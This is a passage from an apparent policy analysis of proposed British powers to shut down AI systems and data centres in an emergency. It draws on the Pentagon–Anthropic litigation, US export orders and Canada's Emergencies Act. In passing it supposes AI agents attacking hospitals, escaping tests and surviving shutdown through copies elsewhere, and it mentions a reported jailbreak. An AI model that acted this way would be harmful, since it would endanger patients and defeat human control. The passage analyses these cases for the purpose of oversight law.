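| A developer is training a dangerous model in one British data centre | It stops the training, though the developer could start again abroad |
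| A harmful system runs in several countries at once | It removes one site, and the others may take over |
| Many people hold copies of a dangerous open-weight model | It stops only the copies in that building |
| An agent attacks British hospitals from abroad | Nothing, unless the attack also depends on machines in Britain |
| A foreign company builds a superintelligent system abroad | Nothing |

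The hospital case still supports a power to stop AI systems, provided that the agent has no working copy elsewhere. The government's objection does not refute it, because the minister is trying to stop one copy from doing damage, not to eliminate the model everywhere. Other copies matter only if they join the attack. Even a shutdown that forced the agent to move could give the hospitals a few hours to disconnect.

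Narayan's own example in June relied on the same reasoning. If an organisation can protect itself by isolating an AI model, stopping a model locally can be worthwhile even if it remains available elsewhere.

The argument for a power to stop AI training also holds up. Miotti said that NC12 would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil, but as drafted it excludes any model that is not yet in use, and so does not cover training.

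Attackers might avoid British data centres once a shutdown power existed. The power would then be most useful against accidents, such as an agent escaping from a test, and against attackers who had hijacked machines in Britain.

Harm to other customers is a more serious difficulty, because trading systems, settlement systems and market-data services may share the infrastructure that the minister wants to close. Isolating the dangerous system alone would be more proportionate, but the operator would need to know which machines it was running on, what else depended on them, and how to cut it off. A-Team Insight points out that an operator without that knowledge may have to choose between leaving the system running and disabling unrelated services. Operators could instead prepare to revoke the system's passwords, block its access to outside tools and freeze its task queue. These steps would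 also deal with some of the actions that continue after a power cut.

Burnham is right to seek an international agreement for emergencies that begin abroad. The American order took two models offline worldwide because their developer was subject to American law, and no British clause could do that. But Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" includes a guarantee that people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". A country that signed it would still need a legal means to step in at home.

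### Drafting before the emergency

If a serious AI emergency occurs and ministers lack a suitable power, they will probably ask Parliament to grant one quickly, as they did for the steel industry in 2025, when Parliament passed an Act in a day. Drafting the power in advance gives MPs and peers time to find mistakes and win concessions, as the Lords did over pensions.

They may still use that time badly. NC12 was not drafted under time pressure, yet Melanie Ward, a Labour MP who spoke for it in June, misdescribed its safeguards. She told the Commons that any operator who received a direction would have an immediate right to a High Court review, but the clause gives that right only when the minister uses the enforcement powers. She also said that the clause included proportionality, a word that does not appear in it.

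A government with a majority can also refuse limits when it has time to consider them. The Conservative MP Ben Spencer wanted ministers to keep a register of hostile states, based on advice from the intelligence agency GCHQ, to guide their use of the Bill's direction powers. He argued that such decisions could not be left to "political whim", though he worried that a government would be too reluctant to act. Narayan replied that robust intelligence would always underpin the powers, and MPs rejected the register by 258 votes to 151, as Hansard records.

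The opposite worry is that having the power would tempt governments to use it. A minister who would never ask Parliament for permission to silence an AI service might use a power that already existed, and officials might gradually apply it to lesser problems. Smith's complaint about the "very broad discretion" in the October clause reflects this concern. The history of emergency powers provides plenty of evidence on how often governments give in to that temptation.

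Without a dedicated power, ministers would still be tempted to use broader ones. They would have the Civil Contingencies Act, whatever remains of the prerogative and, soon, the Bill's direction powers. None of these has limits designed for AI shutdowns. A narrow AI power would improve on them only if it also stopped ministers from using them to avoid its conditions.

### Investment, access and false reassurance

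Even under a well-drafted power, data centre operators would have to pay for equipment and exercises, and would risk closure because of something a customer had done. A bank choosing where to put its trading systems might prefer a building that no minister could shut. Ward told MPs that the costs of installing kill switches would be "minimal" beside the losses from major cyber-attacks, but she gave no figure, and her comparison leaves out any investment that goes elsewhere.

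At least one company in the industry supports the idea. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud provider Civo, called emergency powers "a necessary safeguard" but said they solved only half the problem, because Britain depends too heavily on foreign technology. He has a commercial interest in that argument, but his customers' fears may be real. In a survey by the technology company Proton, reported by ITPro, 74% of respondents were worried about losing access to services. The context was the possibility that an American government would cut off cloud services, so a British power would add to a risk that businesses already face.

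A foreign developer might also delay releasing a model in Britain, especially under the Lords version, which threatens AI providers with prison. Losing access to a model can itself be harmful. NEPIC's law-firm article *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* points out that the American order cut off British users without warning. A British shutdown could also cut off a hospital that relied on the model.

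The last drawback is false reassurance. Ministers who believed they could shut AI systems down might spend less on defences against attacks from abroad, which no British shutdown would stop. The government says it is building those defences. Its pilots have used AI to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, and it plans to look at how companies could report near misses. The Budget provided another £500 million for AI testing, cyber-defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The exercises that NC12 requires would also guard against complacency, because an operator that could not isolate one customer's system in a drill would discover the problem before an emergency.

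## How emergency powers are misused and whether law prevents it

Ministers can misuse an emergency power in at least six ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

The most obvious misuse is pretext, which means giving a false reason for an order. The minister in the pretext case calls an embarrassing AI service a security threat. Another minister might halt one developer's model over a flaw that every model shares, in order to favour a rival company. A pretextual order can meet every requirement of the statute, so a court has to look for the real motive in the timing of the order or in how the government treated similar companies.

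Emergency powers can drift without anyone acting dishonestly, when a government applies a power made for one problem to another that the wording happens to cover. In 2008, Britain used an Act passed after the September 11 attacks to freeze assets of the Icelandic bank Landsbanki. Ministers might similarly use an AI power first against a system that attacks hospitals, then against one that gives dangerous medical advice, and later against one that helps people avoid tax.

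An order can also have a proper purpose and still be too broad. For example, a government might close a whole data centre to stop one agent that the operator could have isolated, or ban all of a developer's models because one is dangerous.

A minister can misuse a power just by threatening to use it. A minister who can shut down a model could, for instance, press its developer to make it help with surveillance or stop criticising a policy. If the developer gives in, a court has no order to review and Parliament has nothing to debate. From outside, this looks like the voluntary cooperation that a backstop power is supposed to encourage. The pension power also works as a threat, but Parliament approved what ministers would be asking for.

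The last two kinds of misuse make the others harder to correct. Ministers may conceal an order for longer than security requires, as British ministers did with some telecoms directions. A developer that lost customers through secret directions could not find out whether its competitors had been treated the same way. Ministers may also refuse to give up a power. The US Energy Department has kept coal plants open by issuing one short emergency order after another. With AI, officials could always justify another renewal by pointing to the next version of the model. The American constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman has proposed that each renewal of emergency powers should require a larger majority than the last.

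### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented use of security powers against an AI developer occurred in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the events, most of which neither side contests.

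American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, instructed his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet wage autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible.

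On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a company from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. He never carried out the second threat, but he had already used the threat of both powers to bargain over how an AI model could be used.

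Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He issued the formal determination on 3 March.

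The designation rested on two statutes. The older one, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, is aimed at an "adversary" who might "sabotage" a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise subvert it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. According to Lawfare, the only publicly reported use of either statute before 2026 was a September 2025 order against Acronis AG, a Swiss cyber-security firm with reported Russian ties, and that order covered only intelligence contracts.

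### The government's case and the company's

The government mainly argued that elected leaders should decide how the military fights. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. A general who plans an operation around software needs to know that its maker will not object halfway through.

Officials could also point to specific incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that, according to the court's opinion, Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court linked this to the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Emil Michael,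 the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether the company might make its software stop working.

Anthropic replied that it could not do so. Once the department has installed a Claude model, the company cannot see, alter or switch off that copy. The department tests each new version and decides when to install it. Amodei had told officials before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation. He had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

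The government then relied more on concerns about future models. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time", because the department would still worry that the model was unpredictable. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" and that the department had used the designation because it needed to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer answered that a government that did not trust the company could simply stop buying from it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported the exchange.

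That answer is convincing for the department's own purchases, but less so for its contractors, who might keep using Claude in the systems they supply. When the government made this point in court, Judge Lin, who heard the California case, replied that the ordinary procurement rules already appeared to cover subcontractors and that Michael had not raised the problem in his memo.

### Two statutes and two rulings

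Congress allowed only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeal court in Washington, to hear challenges under the 2018 Act, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. It won in California, where Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against almost all of them on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that arguing openly for a contract term was not sabotage, and that the government's reasons appeared to be a pretext.

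Her evidence on pretext shows what a court can find when it obtains the documents. The only analysis supporting the designation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael provided it while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his six identical letters discussed none. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

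Lin also thought that the threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. This argument is not conclusive, since a government may reasonably consider a product essential and its supplier unreliable. The continuing negotiations would also make sense if the contract term was the only problem. But the government's lawyers later said that the risk existed whatever the contract allowed, which makes it hard to explain why Michael was still trying to sign a contract.

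An order without statutory authority can still scare away customers until a court blocks it. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic was far too broad, and the department never withdrew it, even though the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's measures, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

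The D.C. Circuit, however, refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

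The majority held that "manipulate" does not imply a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not reach an installed copy, but the majority held that this did not matter because the department could not keep using old models for ever. The judges accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. They also found that he had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail.

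Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). She read "manipulate" in the Act to mean deliberate subversion, because it appears alongside words like "sabotage". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. That would make the designation a continuing threat to every AI supplier.

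The majority's reading seems too broad. Every software company decides how its product behaves and changes that behavior in later versions, so almost any supplier could meet the definition if it insisted on a restriction that the government disliked. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The Act has other conditions, including a requirement to consider less intrusive measures, but the court set a low standard for that one too.

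The D.C. Circuit's comments on the California ruling are the most useful part of its opinion for anyone drafting a power over AI. The court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. The same minister had acted against Anthropic on the same facts under both statutes, but the words "adversary" and "sabotage" in section 3252 gave the company protection that "any person" and "manipulate" in the broader statute did not. The wording does not fully explain the different outcomes, because the two courts also disagreed about retaliation. The narrower statute did little to help Anthropic in practice, because the government could still use the broader one.

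A British minister could do something similar with the vendor-related directions proposed in the CSR Bill, because the conditions for issuing them are also loose. Every measure must address the risk that justified it, but a court that accepted the minister's account of the risk would probably accept the measure too.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the designation under the 2018 Act remains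 in force, but the one under section 3252 does not.

### The restrictions on access to AI models

The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic came from a separate part of the government and was based on export control law, which can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. That would explain why the order applied to Anthropic's foreign staff.

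Anthropic believed the order was a response to a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that someone had reported to the government. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, the company said it had checked the report and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. If so, the order singled out one developer for a risk that several developers' models posed.

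Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. The request needed no legal power, although OpenAI had just seen what an order could do to a competitor. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, once Anthropic could check users' nationality, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* describes these events and a lawsuit by Legion, a legal AI start-up whose developers in Canada had lost access. A lawyer quoted in the article pointed out that export controls on products such as semiconductors generally set out restrictions in advance, so companies can plan for them.

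Some observers suspected that the Pentagon dispute had influenced the order. In Hyperdimensional's *leviathan waking*, Dean Ball argued that the administration's published policy did not require Anthropic to get approval before releasing Fable, and that a planned testing programme was voluntary and had not begun. But he thought the company should have had the common sense to be cautious during a bitter dispute with the government.

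The evidence of pretext is much weaker here than in the Pentagon case. Officials had a specific security report, and they also approached OpenAI, which suggests they were worried about what the newest models could do. Anthropic received an order and OpenAI only a request, but Anthropic had already released its model, while OpenAI could still hold its own back. It is clearer that the order was too broad, because it concerned foreign users but ended up cutting off Americans too.

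### Whether law restrains governments in an emergency

In their 2010 book *The Executive Unbound*, the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that law does little to restrain a modern executive, especially in a crisis, which suggests that better drafting would not help much. In their view, legislators learn what is happening too late and hand over broad powers. Judges defer because they know they have less information than the government and do not want to be responsible for a disaster. They argue that the real restraint is political, because leaders need votes and public trust, and sometimes limit their own freedom of action to show that they can be trusted.

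The D.C. Circuit's reluctance to interfere during a war fits Posner and Vermeule's theory. The California case is harder to reconcile with it, because a judge suspended the orders of a president and a cabinet secretary within a month. *The Bound Executive*, a 2021 article by the constitutional scholars Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg, offers wider evidence against the theory. It examined responses to the coronavirus pandemic around the world and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had often restrained national leaders.

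Political restraint is also least reliable when a minister invokes emergency powers on a pretext to influence an election, because voters can punish the abuse only through that same election. They might do so if the AI service that was shut down is popular and journalists expose the lie in time. But the minister controls the secret evidence, and the shutdown may have removed the service that would have been most useful for challenging the minister's claims.

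In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus distinguishes a legal "black hole", where no law restrains the government, from a "grey hole", where some legal controls exist but are too weak to stop it doing as it likes. He considers grey holes worse because they make unrestrained power look lawful.

*Liversidge v Anderson* was a British case from the Second World War about regulations that allowed the home secretary to detain people if he had "reasonable cause to believe" that they had hostile associations. Most of the Law Lords decided it was enough for him to *think* he had reasonable cause. Lord Atkin dissented, and later judges accepted that he had been right. NC12's requirement of "reasonable grounds to believe" would do little to limit the government if a court read it the same way during an AI emergency.

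Dyzenhaus's warning is persuasive in the pretext case. If a judge asks only whether the minister considered the service a threat, the minister will probably win and can then tell voters that a court approved the shutdown. With no review at all, the order would at least be recognizable as an unchecked use of power.

But even deferential review can be useful. In the Anthropic litigation, the government had to produce its records and, when challenged, dropped its claim that the company could disable Claude during an operation. The D.C. Circuit was less demanding. It excused Hegseth's failure to hear Anthropic before the designation because he had heard and rejected its arguments afterwards. A hearing before an official who has already announced that his decision is "final" comes close to a grey hole. Dyzenhaus still wants judges to examine the government's reasons properly in emergencies, and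 he supports specialised bodies that can see secret evidence.

In his 2003 article *Chaos and Rules*, University of Minnesota law professor Oren Gross argues that officials facing a grave threat may break the law if they openly admit it and then ask the public to approve. The public could approve or refuse through Parliament, an election or a jury. Gross thinks the risk of punishment would make officials hesitate, and that keeping some emergency action outside the law would avoid the permanent damage done by stretching ordinary law to fit a crisis.

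His approach could work in the hospital case. A minister with no shutdown power could tell the data centre to disconnect the agent, admit that the order was unlawful, and ask Parliament for an Act protecting everyone who obeyed. But the owner might refuse, because it would have to risk lawsuits from its customers before knowing whether Parliament would agree. A statute authorising the shutdown in advance would remove that risk.

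Gross's approach fails when the emergency is a pretext. A dishonest minister will not admit to breaking the law, and if the shutdown helps the government win, it will have helped elect the majority in the new Parliament. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic was also outside the law, but he issued it as a binding order and never admitted that he lacked the authority.

### What happens across countries

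Nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. By the count of economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency at least once between 1985 and 2014.

In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt compared countries by how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much power it gains by doing so. Controlling for the severity of natural disasters, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They had not expected this, and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that human rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

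The second finding supports strict triggers. The first is harder to interpret, because countries with weak public services may both give their leaders strong emergency powers and cope badly with earthquakes, in which case the constitution would have little to do with the deaths.

In their 2021 article *Autocratization by Decree*, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so a country with a 4% chance of decline in an ordinary year, for example, would have a 7% chance during an emergency. Most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage in that case.

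The COVID-19 pandemic confronted most of the world with the same threat at once. In *Pandemic Backsliding* (2021), Amanda Edgell and colleagues tracked 144 countries for breaches of democratic standards, such as emergency measures with no time limit or restrictions on the media. They found no clear link between these breaches and lower death rates. This weakens the claim that governments must choose between safety and legal limits, at least in an emergency that lasts for months. An AI emergency might last for hours, and a legal limit that delays the response by a day would then matter far more.

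These correlations cannot establish that emergency powers cause democratic decline. A leader who already intends to weaken democracy may declare an emergency as a first step, and would probably have found another way without one. A war or an attempted coup can also cause both the emergency and the decline. Researchers can control for such events, but they cannot measure a leader's intentions or observe the same country without its emergency.

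The data also provide little evidence about narrow powers. An order to shut down one data centre would not appear in these studies unless the government also declared a general emergency, and a threat that made a developer quietly change its model would not appear at all.

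## Defining the emergency and limiting what can be ordered

An emergency power's trigger determines when a minister may use it. Drafters have to decide which harms count, how large and imminent they must be, how they must be connected to what the minister wants to stop, and how sure the minister must be.

A trigger such as "if an AI system endangers public safety" specifies only the type of harm. It would cover an agent that disables hospitals, but also a chatbot that gives one person bad advice about which wild mushrooms are safe to eat. Adding "large-scale" would exclude the chatbot case, but people could still disagree about how large the harm must be. A numerical threshold, such as 100,000 people without an essential service, would settle that question. However, officials may have no reliable count in the first hours of an attack, and the power would not cover an emergency that affected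 90,000 people.

The wording of the definition determines how likely the harm must be. In the Lords, Baroness Neville-Jones tabled an amendment to the CSR Bill that would define an incident as an event "likely to have" an adverse effect, in place of one "capable of having" it. Almost any software fault is capable of having an adverse effect. Imminence is a separate question, because even a fault that is certain to cause damage does not justify an immediate order if the damage is a year away.

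The law must require a causal link between the AI system and the harm, and also that stopping the system would help prevent or reduce that harm. With only the first requirement, the minister could shut down systems that caused a disaster but can no longer affect it.

The remaining choice is how far a court can check the minister's belief. "There is an emergency" is an objective test, "the minister considers that there is an emergency" is a subjective one, and NC12's "reasonable grounds to believe" falls between them. Canada's Federal Court said this middle test is met at the "point where credibly-based probability replaces suspicion", Canadian Lawyer reported.

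A minister with six hours to decide cannot be certain that there is an emergency, so requiring every element of the emergency to exist in fact would encourage waiting. But some facts are easy to check in that time, such as whether the dangerous system is running in the building the minister wants to close. An Act could require those facts to be true, but only reasonable grounds for believing the rest.

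### The Civil Contingencies Act step by step

The fuel crisis and floods of 2000 and the foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2001 led to Britain's general emergency law. A review after those events concluded that the existing legislation was no longer adequate, according to the Civil Contingencies Secretariat's guide to the Act.

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK or one of its regions. War or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security also qualifies. Damage to human welfare has a closed list of meanings:

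- loss of life, illness, injury, homelessness or damage to property;
- disruption of the supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel;
- disruption of communications, transport or health services.

The hospital case fits this list easily, although the Act does not mention AI. The list does not include embarrassment to the government. Ministers can change which disruptions count only if both Houses approve first.

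Three conditions then apply. The emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. The regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it. The need for them must be urgent. The minister need only be "satisfied" that these conditions are met, which is closer to a subjective test than an objective one, but must sign a statement that the regulations are appropriate, proportionate and compatible with human rights.

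The Act discourages ministers from using it where existing law would do, though less strictly than a true last-resort rule would. New regulations count as necessary if existing legislation "might be insufficiently effective", or if relying on it or finding out whether it applies would risk serious delay. This would suit the hospital case well, because the minister would not have to try every other law first or wait for lawyers to establish whether those laws apply.

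Once the conditions are met, the regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could. They can confiscate property without compensation, override other Acts and let officials give spoken orders. However, the Act sets a few fixed limits. The regulations cannot conscript anyone, ban strikes, create an offence that carries more than three months in prison or change criminal procedure. They also cannot amend the Human Rights Act or Part 2 itself, so a government cannot use an emergency to remove the limits on its emergency powers.

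The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if both Houses of Parliament do not approve them within seven days of ministers putting them before Parliament. The Houses can also amend or reject them. If Parliament is in recess, it must return within five days. But a minister can make new regulations when the old ones lapse, and the recall rule does not apply while Parliament is dissolved for an election. In the pretext case, a minister might therefore avoid a vote until after polling day, although the regulations would still lapse after 30 days.

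### Why ministers turned to other laws in 2020

Ministers did not use the emergency powers in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to respond to the coronavirus pandemic, although it seemed to be the kind of emergency Parliament had written the Act for. In March 2020 they instead took a new Coronavirus Act through Parliament in under a week and imposed the English lockdown under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* (2004) give an epidemic as an example of an event that could meet the definition of an emergency in Part 1, which is similar to the definition that governs emergency powers in Part 2.

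Jacob Rees-Mogg, then leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that the government had known about the problem too early for it to qualify under the 2004 Act. The Act's definition does not exclude an emergency that ministers foresaw. But the need for regulations must be urgent, and a court might have asked why a government with weeks of warning had not gone to Parliament.

The time limits probably mattered too. Restrictions in England continued, with interruptions, for almost two years. Under the 2004 Act, ministers would have had to remake them about two dozen times and win a vote in both Houses within a week each time. Under the 1984 Act, they had 28 days to get approval, not counting long recesses, and the first lockdown regulations could run for six months. In December 2020, the Court of Appeal confirmed in a case brought by Simon Dolan that the 1984 Act was broad enough to authorise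 a national lockdown.

The 2004 Act is also cumbersome for a small emergency. Regulations made under it must provide for a coordinator in every affected region, so a minister would have to appoint a regional official even to close one data centre.

In 2020, ministers did not use the 2004 Act, but they still imposed a lockdown. They did so under a law with looser limits, so the 2004 Act's safeguards did not apply. One defence of their choice is that the 2004 Act itself steers ministers towards existing law. That is true, but it means that Britain's strictest emergency statute gives way whenever a looser one covers the same situation.

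Ministers might likewise leave a strict AI shutdown power unused and rely on the CSR Bill's wider direction powers, unless Parliament made the strict power the only lawful way for a minister to shut down an AI system. The time limits would be less of an obstacle than they were in 2020, because an attack may end within a day, while a pandemic lasts far longer than 30 days.

### Canada's Emergencies Act

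Canada's Emergencies Act sets a stricter trigger for emergency powers than Britain's law does, but the government has still used it. Parliament passed the Act in 1988 to replace the War Measures Act, which treated the Cabinet's proclamation as "conclusive evidence" of war or insurrection and so left the courts nothing to review. Pierre Trudeau's government used the older law in 1970 after Quebec separatists kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister.

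The Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) recounts that the original Bill for the new law let the Cabinet declare an emergency if it was "of the opinion" that one existed. Parliament changed this wording to "reasonable grounds" in about 20 places, and the minister in charge, Perrin Beatty, explained that people could then challenge a declaration in court.

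The trigger is a set of nested definitions. To declare a public order emergency, the Cabinet needs reasonable grounds to believe that a threat to the security of Canada exists and is serious enough to be a national emergency. The statute that governs the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) defines such threats, and the relevant part of its definition concerns "serious violence" against people or property for political ends. A national emergency must either endanger Canadians on a scale that a province cannot handle or threaten the government's ability to protect the country's sovereignty and security. It must also be something that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively.

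In late January 2022 hundreds of vehicles in the "Freedom Convoy", a protest against COVID-19 rules, blocked the centre of Ottawa. Other protesters closed border crossings. On 14 February Justin Trudeau's government invoked the Act for the first time. That morning police at Coutts, Alberta, had seized 14 firearms, and prosecutors charged four people with conspiracy to murder. But police had cleared the busiest crossing, the Ambassador Bridge, the day before, after a court granted an ordinary injunction.

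The government banned assemblies that were likely to breach the peace and allowed officials to compel tow-truck operators to help. It also ordered banks to freeze the accounts of anyone "directly or indirectly" engaged in the banned activities. The police gave financial institutions information on about 57 people and organisations, and the institutions froze about 257 accounts. The government ended the emergency after nine days.

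### How the same words produced opposite answers

The Emergencies Act requires a public inquiry after each use. In February 2023 the commissioner, Justice Paul Rouleau, concluded that the government had met the threshold, but observed that words such as "threat" and "serious" leave "scope for reasonable people to disagree".

In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court disagreed with the inquiry and held that the emergency declaration was unreasonable (JURIST, *Federal court judge rules government lacked authority to invoke Emergencies Act*, 2024). Three appeal judges unanimously upheld his ruling in January 2026. They accepted that the Cabinet deserves great deference in choosing whether to declare an emergency, but only once it has met the legal conditions for declaring one.

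The evidence that those conditions were met was thin. The judges held that serious violence to people means at least bodily harm, and that a blocked bridge is not violence to property, however much it costs the economy. Otherwise a government could treat any blockade of a railway or pipeline as an emergency. CSIS had advised that the protests did not threaten the security of Canada as its statute defines the term. The country's most senior civil servant had asked for another assessment, but the government acted before anyone had written it. She admitted in a memo to the prime minister that the legal conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge".

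The head of the national police believed the police had not used all their existing tools, but she could not tell the ministers' crisis group so. A last-resort condition depends on someone telling the decision-maker what is left to try, so an AI statute could give a named official that duty.

The government complains that the judges demanded too much of people who had to act quickly. The Attorney General of Canada's *Applicant's Memorandum of Argument* (2026) accuses them of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight" and argues that their approach "neuters the Act". The government accepts that emergency measures are a last resort, but not that they should be available "only in the most dire and extreme circumstances", according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). When the appeal judges ruled in January,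 a director of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, which brought one of the challenges, said that legal thresholds "do not bend, much less break" in an emergency, according to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026).

Mosley gave the charge of hindsight some support. He admitted that he had first leaned towards finding the government's decision reasonable, that he might have agreed with it had he been in the ministers' place, and that he had seen a fuller record than they had. But the charge is weak against the appeal judges' main points, because the CSIS advice and the doubt in the memo already existed on 14 February, and the bridge had reopened by then.

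The better criticism is that the definition was poorly suited to emergency powers, a view with which Mosley had some sympathy. Parliament had borrowed it from a law meant to restrain an intelligence service, and it left out economic harm, which was much of what worried the government in 2022. Anyone who drafts the trigger for an AI emergency power should decide deliberately whether an attack that stops card payments for a day but injures nobody counts as an emergency.

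The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the case. The docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) lists deadlines for written arguments into May 2027, and the court has not fixed a hearing date. If the rulings stand, a future government may hesitate to use the Act, though its strict wording did not stop the government in this case from using it.

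The rulings also show that a minister should seek more information in the first hour. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), by a scholar who had assisted one of the challengers' lawyers, points out that the judges counted the government's failure to do so against it. In the hospital case, even a one-page assessment from the AI Security Institute would put the minister in a much stronger position.

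### NC12 in the two invented cases

NC12 uses the same "reasonable grounds" test as the Canadian Act, so a British court might examine its conditions just as closely. That would matter in the hospital case, where the agent has compromised hospital networks. The danger is plainly severe, but NC12 covers only systems "made available" to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services.

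The minister can use the underlying model to meet the availability test if its developer sells it widely. But a privately built agent's only contact with essential services is the attack itself, and people would not normally say that an intruder was "made available" to its victims. NC12 could therefore fail in the kind of emergency Sobel wrote it for. Dropping the availability test for any system that is itself causing the compromise would solve the problem.

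NC12 does better in the pretext case than its loose definition of catastrophe suggests. The embarrassing service has not compromised any network, so the minister has no emergency to declare. But a determined minister could find several ways around this in the drafting.

The phrase **"caused, or contributed to"** in NC12 sets no minimum contribution. If a criminal used the embarrassing service to polish an email that tricked a hospital clerk into revealing a password, the service arguably contributed to the compromise. Shutting the service down would achieve nothing, because the criminal has already sent the email, but NC12 does not require a shutdown to be useful. A tighter clause would require the system to be a substantial cause of the harm and the order to be likely to end or reduce it.

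NC12 lets the minister shut down "data centres, or AI systems" in an emergency, but does not require that they be the ones involved. Read literally, it would allow the minister to respond to a genuine attack on hospitals by one company's AI agent by closing a different company's news service. A court would probably reject that reading, since ministers must use a power for the purpose for which Parliament granted it. Limiting the order to "the AI system concerned and the data centre running it" would remove the ambiguity.

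The enforcement powers do not clearly require an emergency. An official needs only a reasonable belief that an offence "may be about to be committed". The 2004 Act is much stricter and requires an emergency that "is about to occur". Under NC12, an inspector who found that the embarrassing service's data centre had not scheduled its next exercise might claim that an offence was about to be committed and close the building. The operator could go to the High Court, but it would be offline in the meantime. Parliament could confine closure to breaches that would prevent a shutdown in a real emergency.

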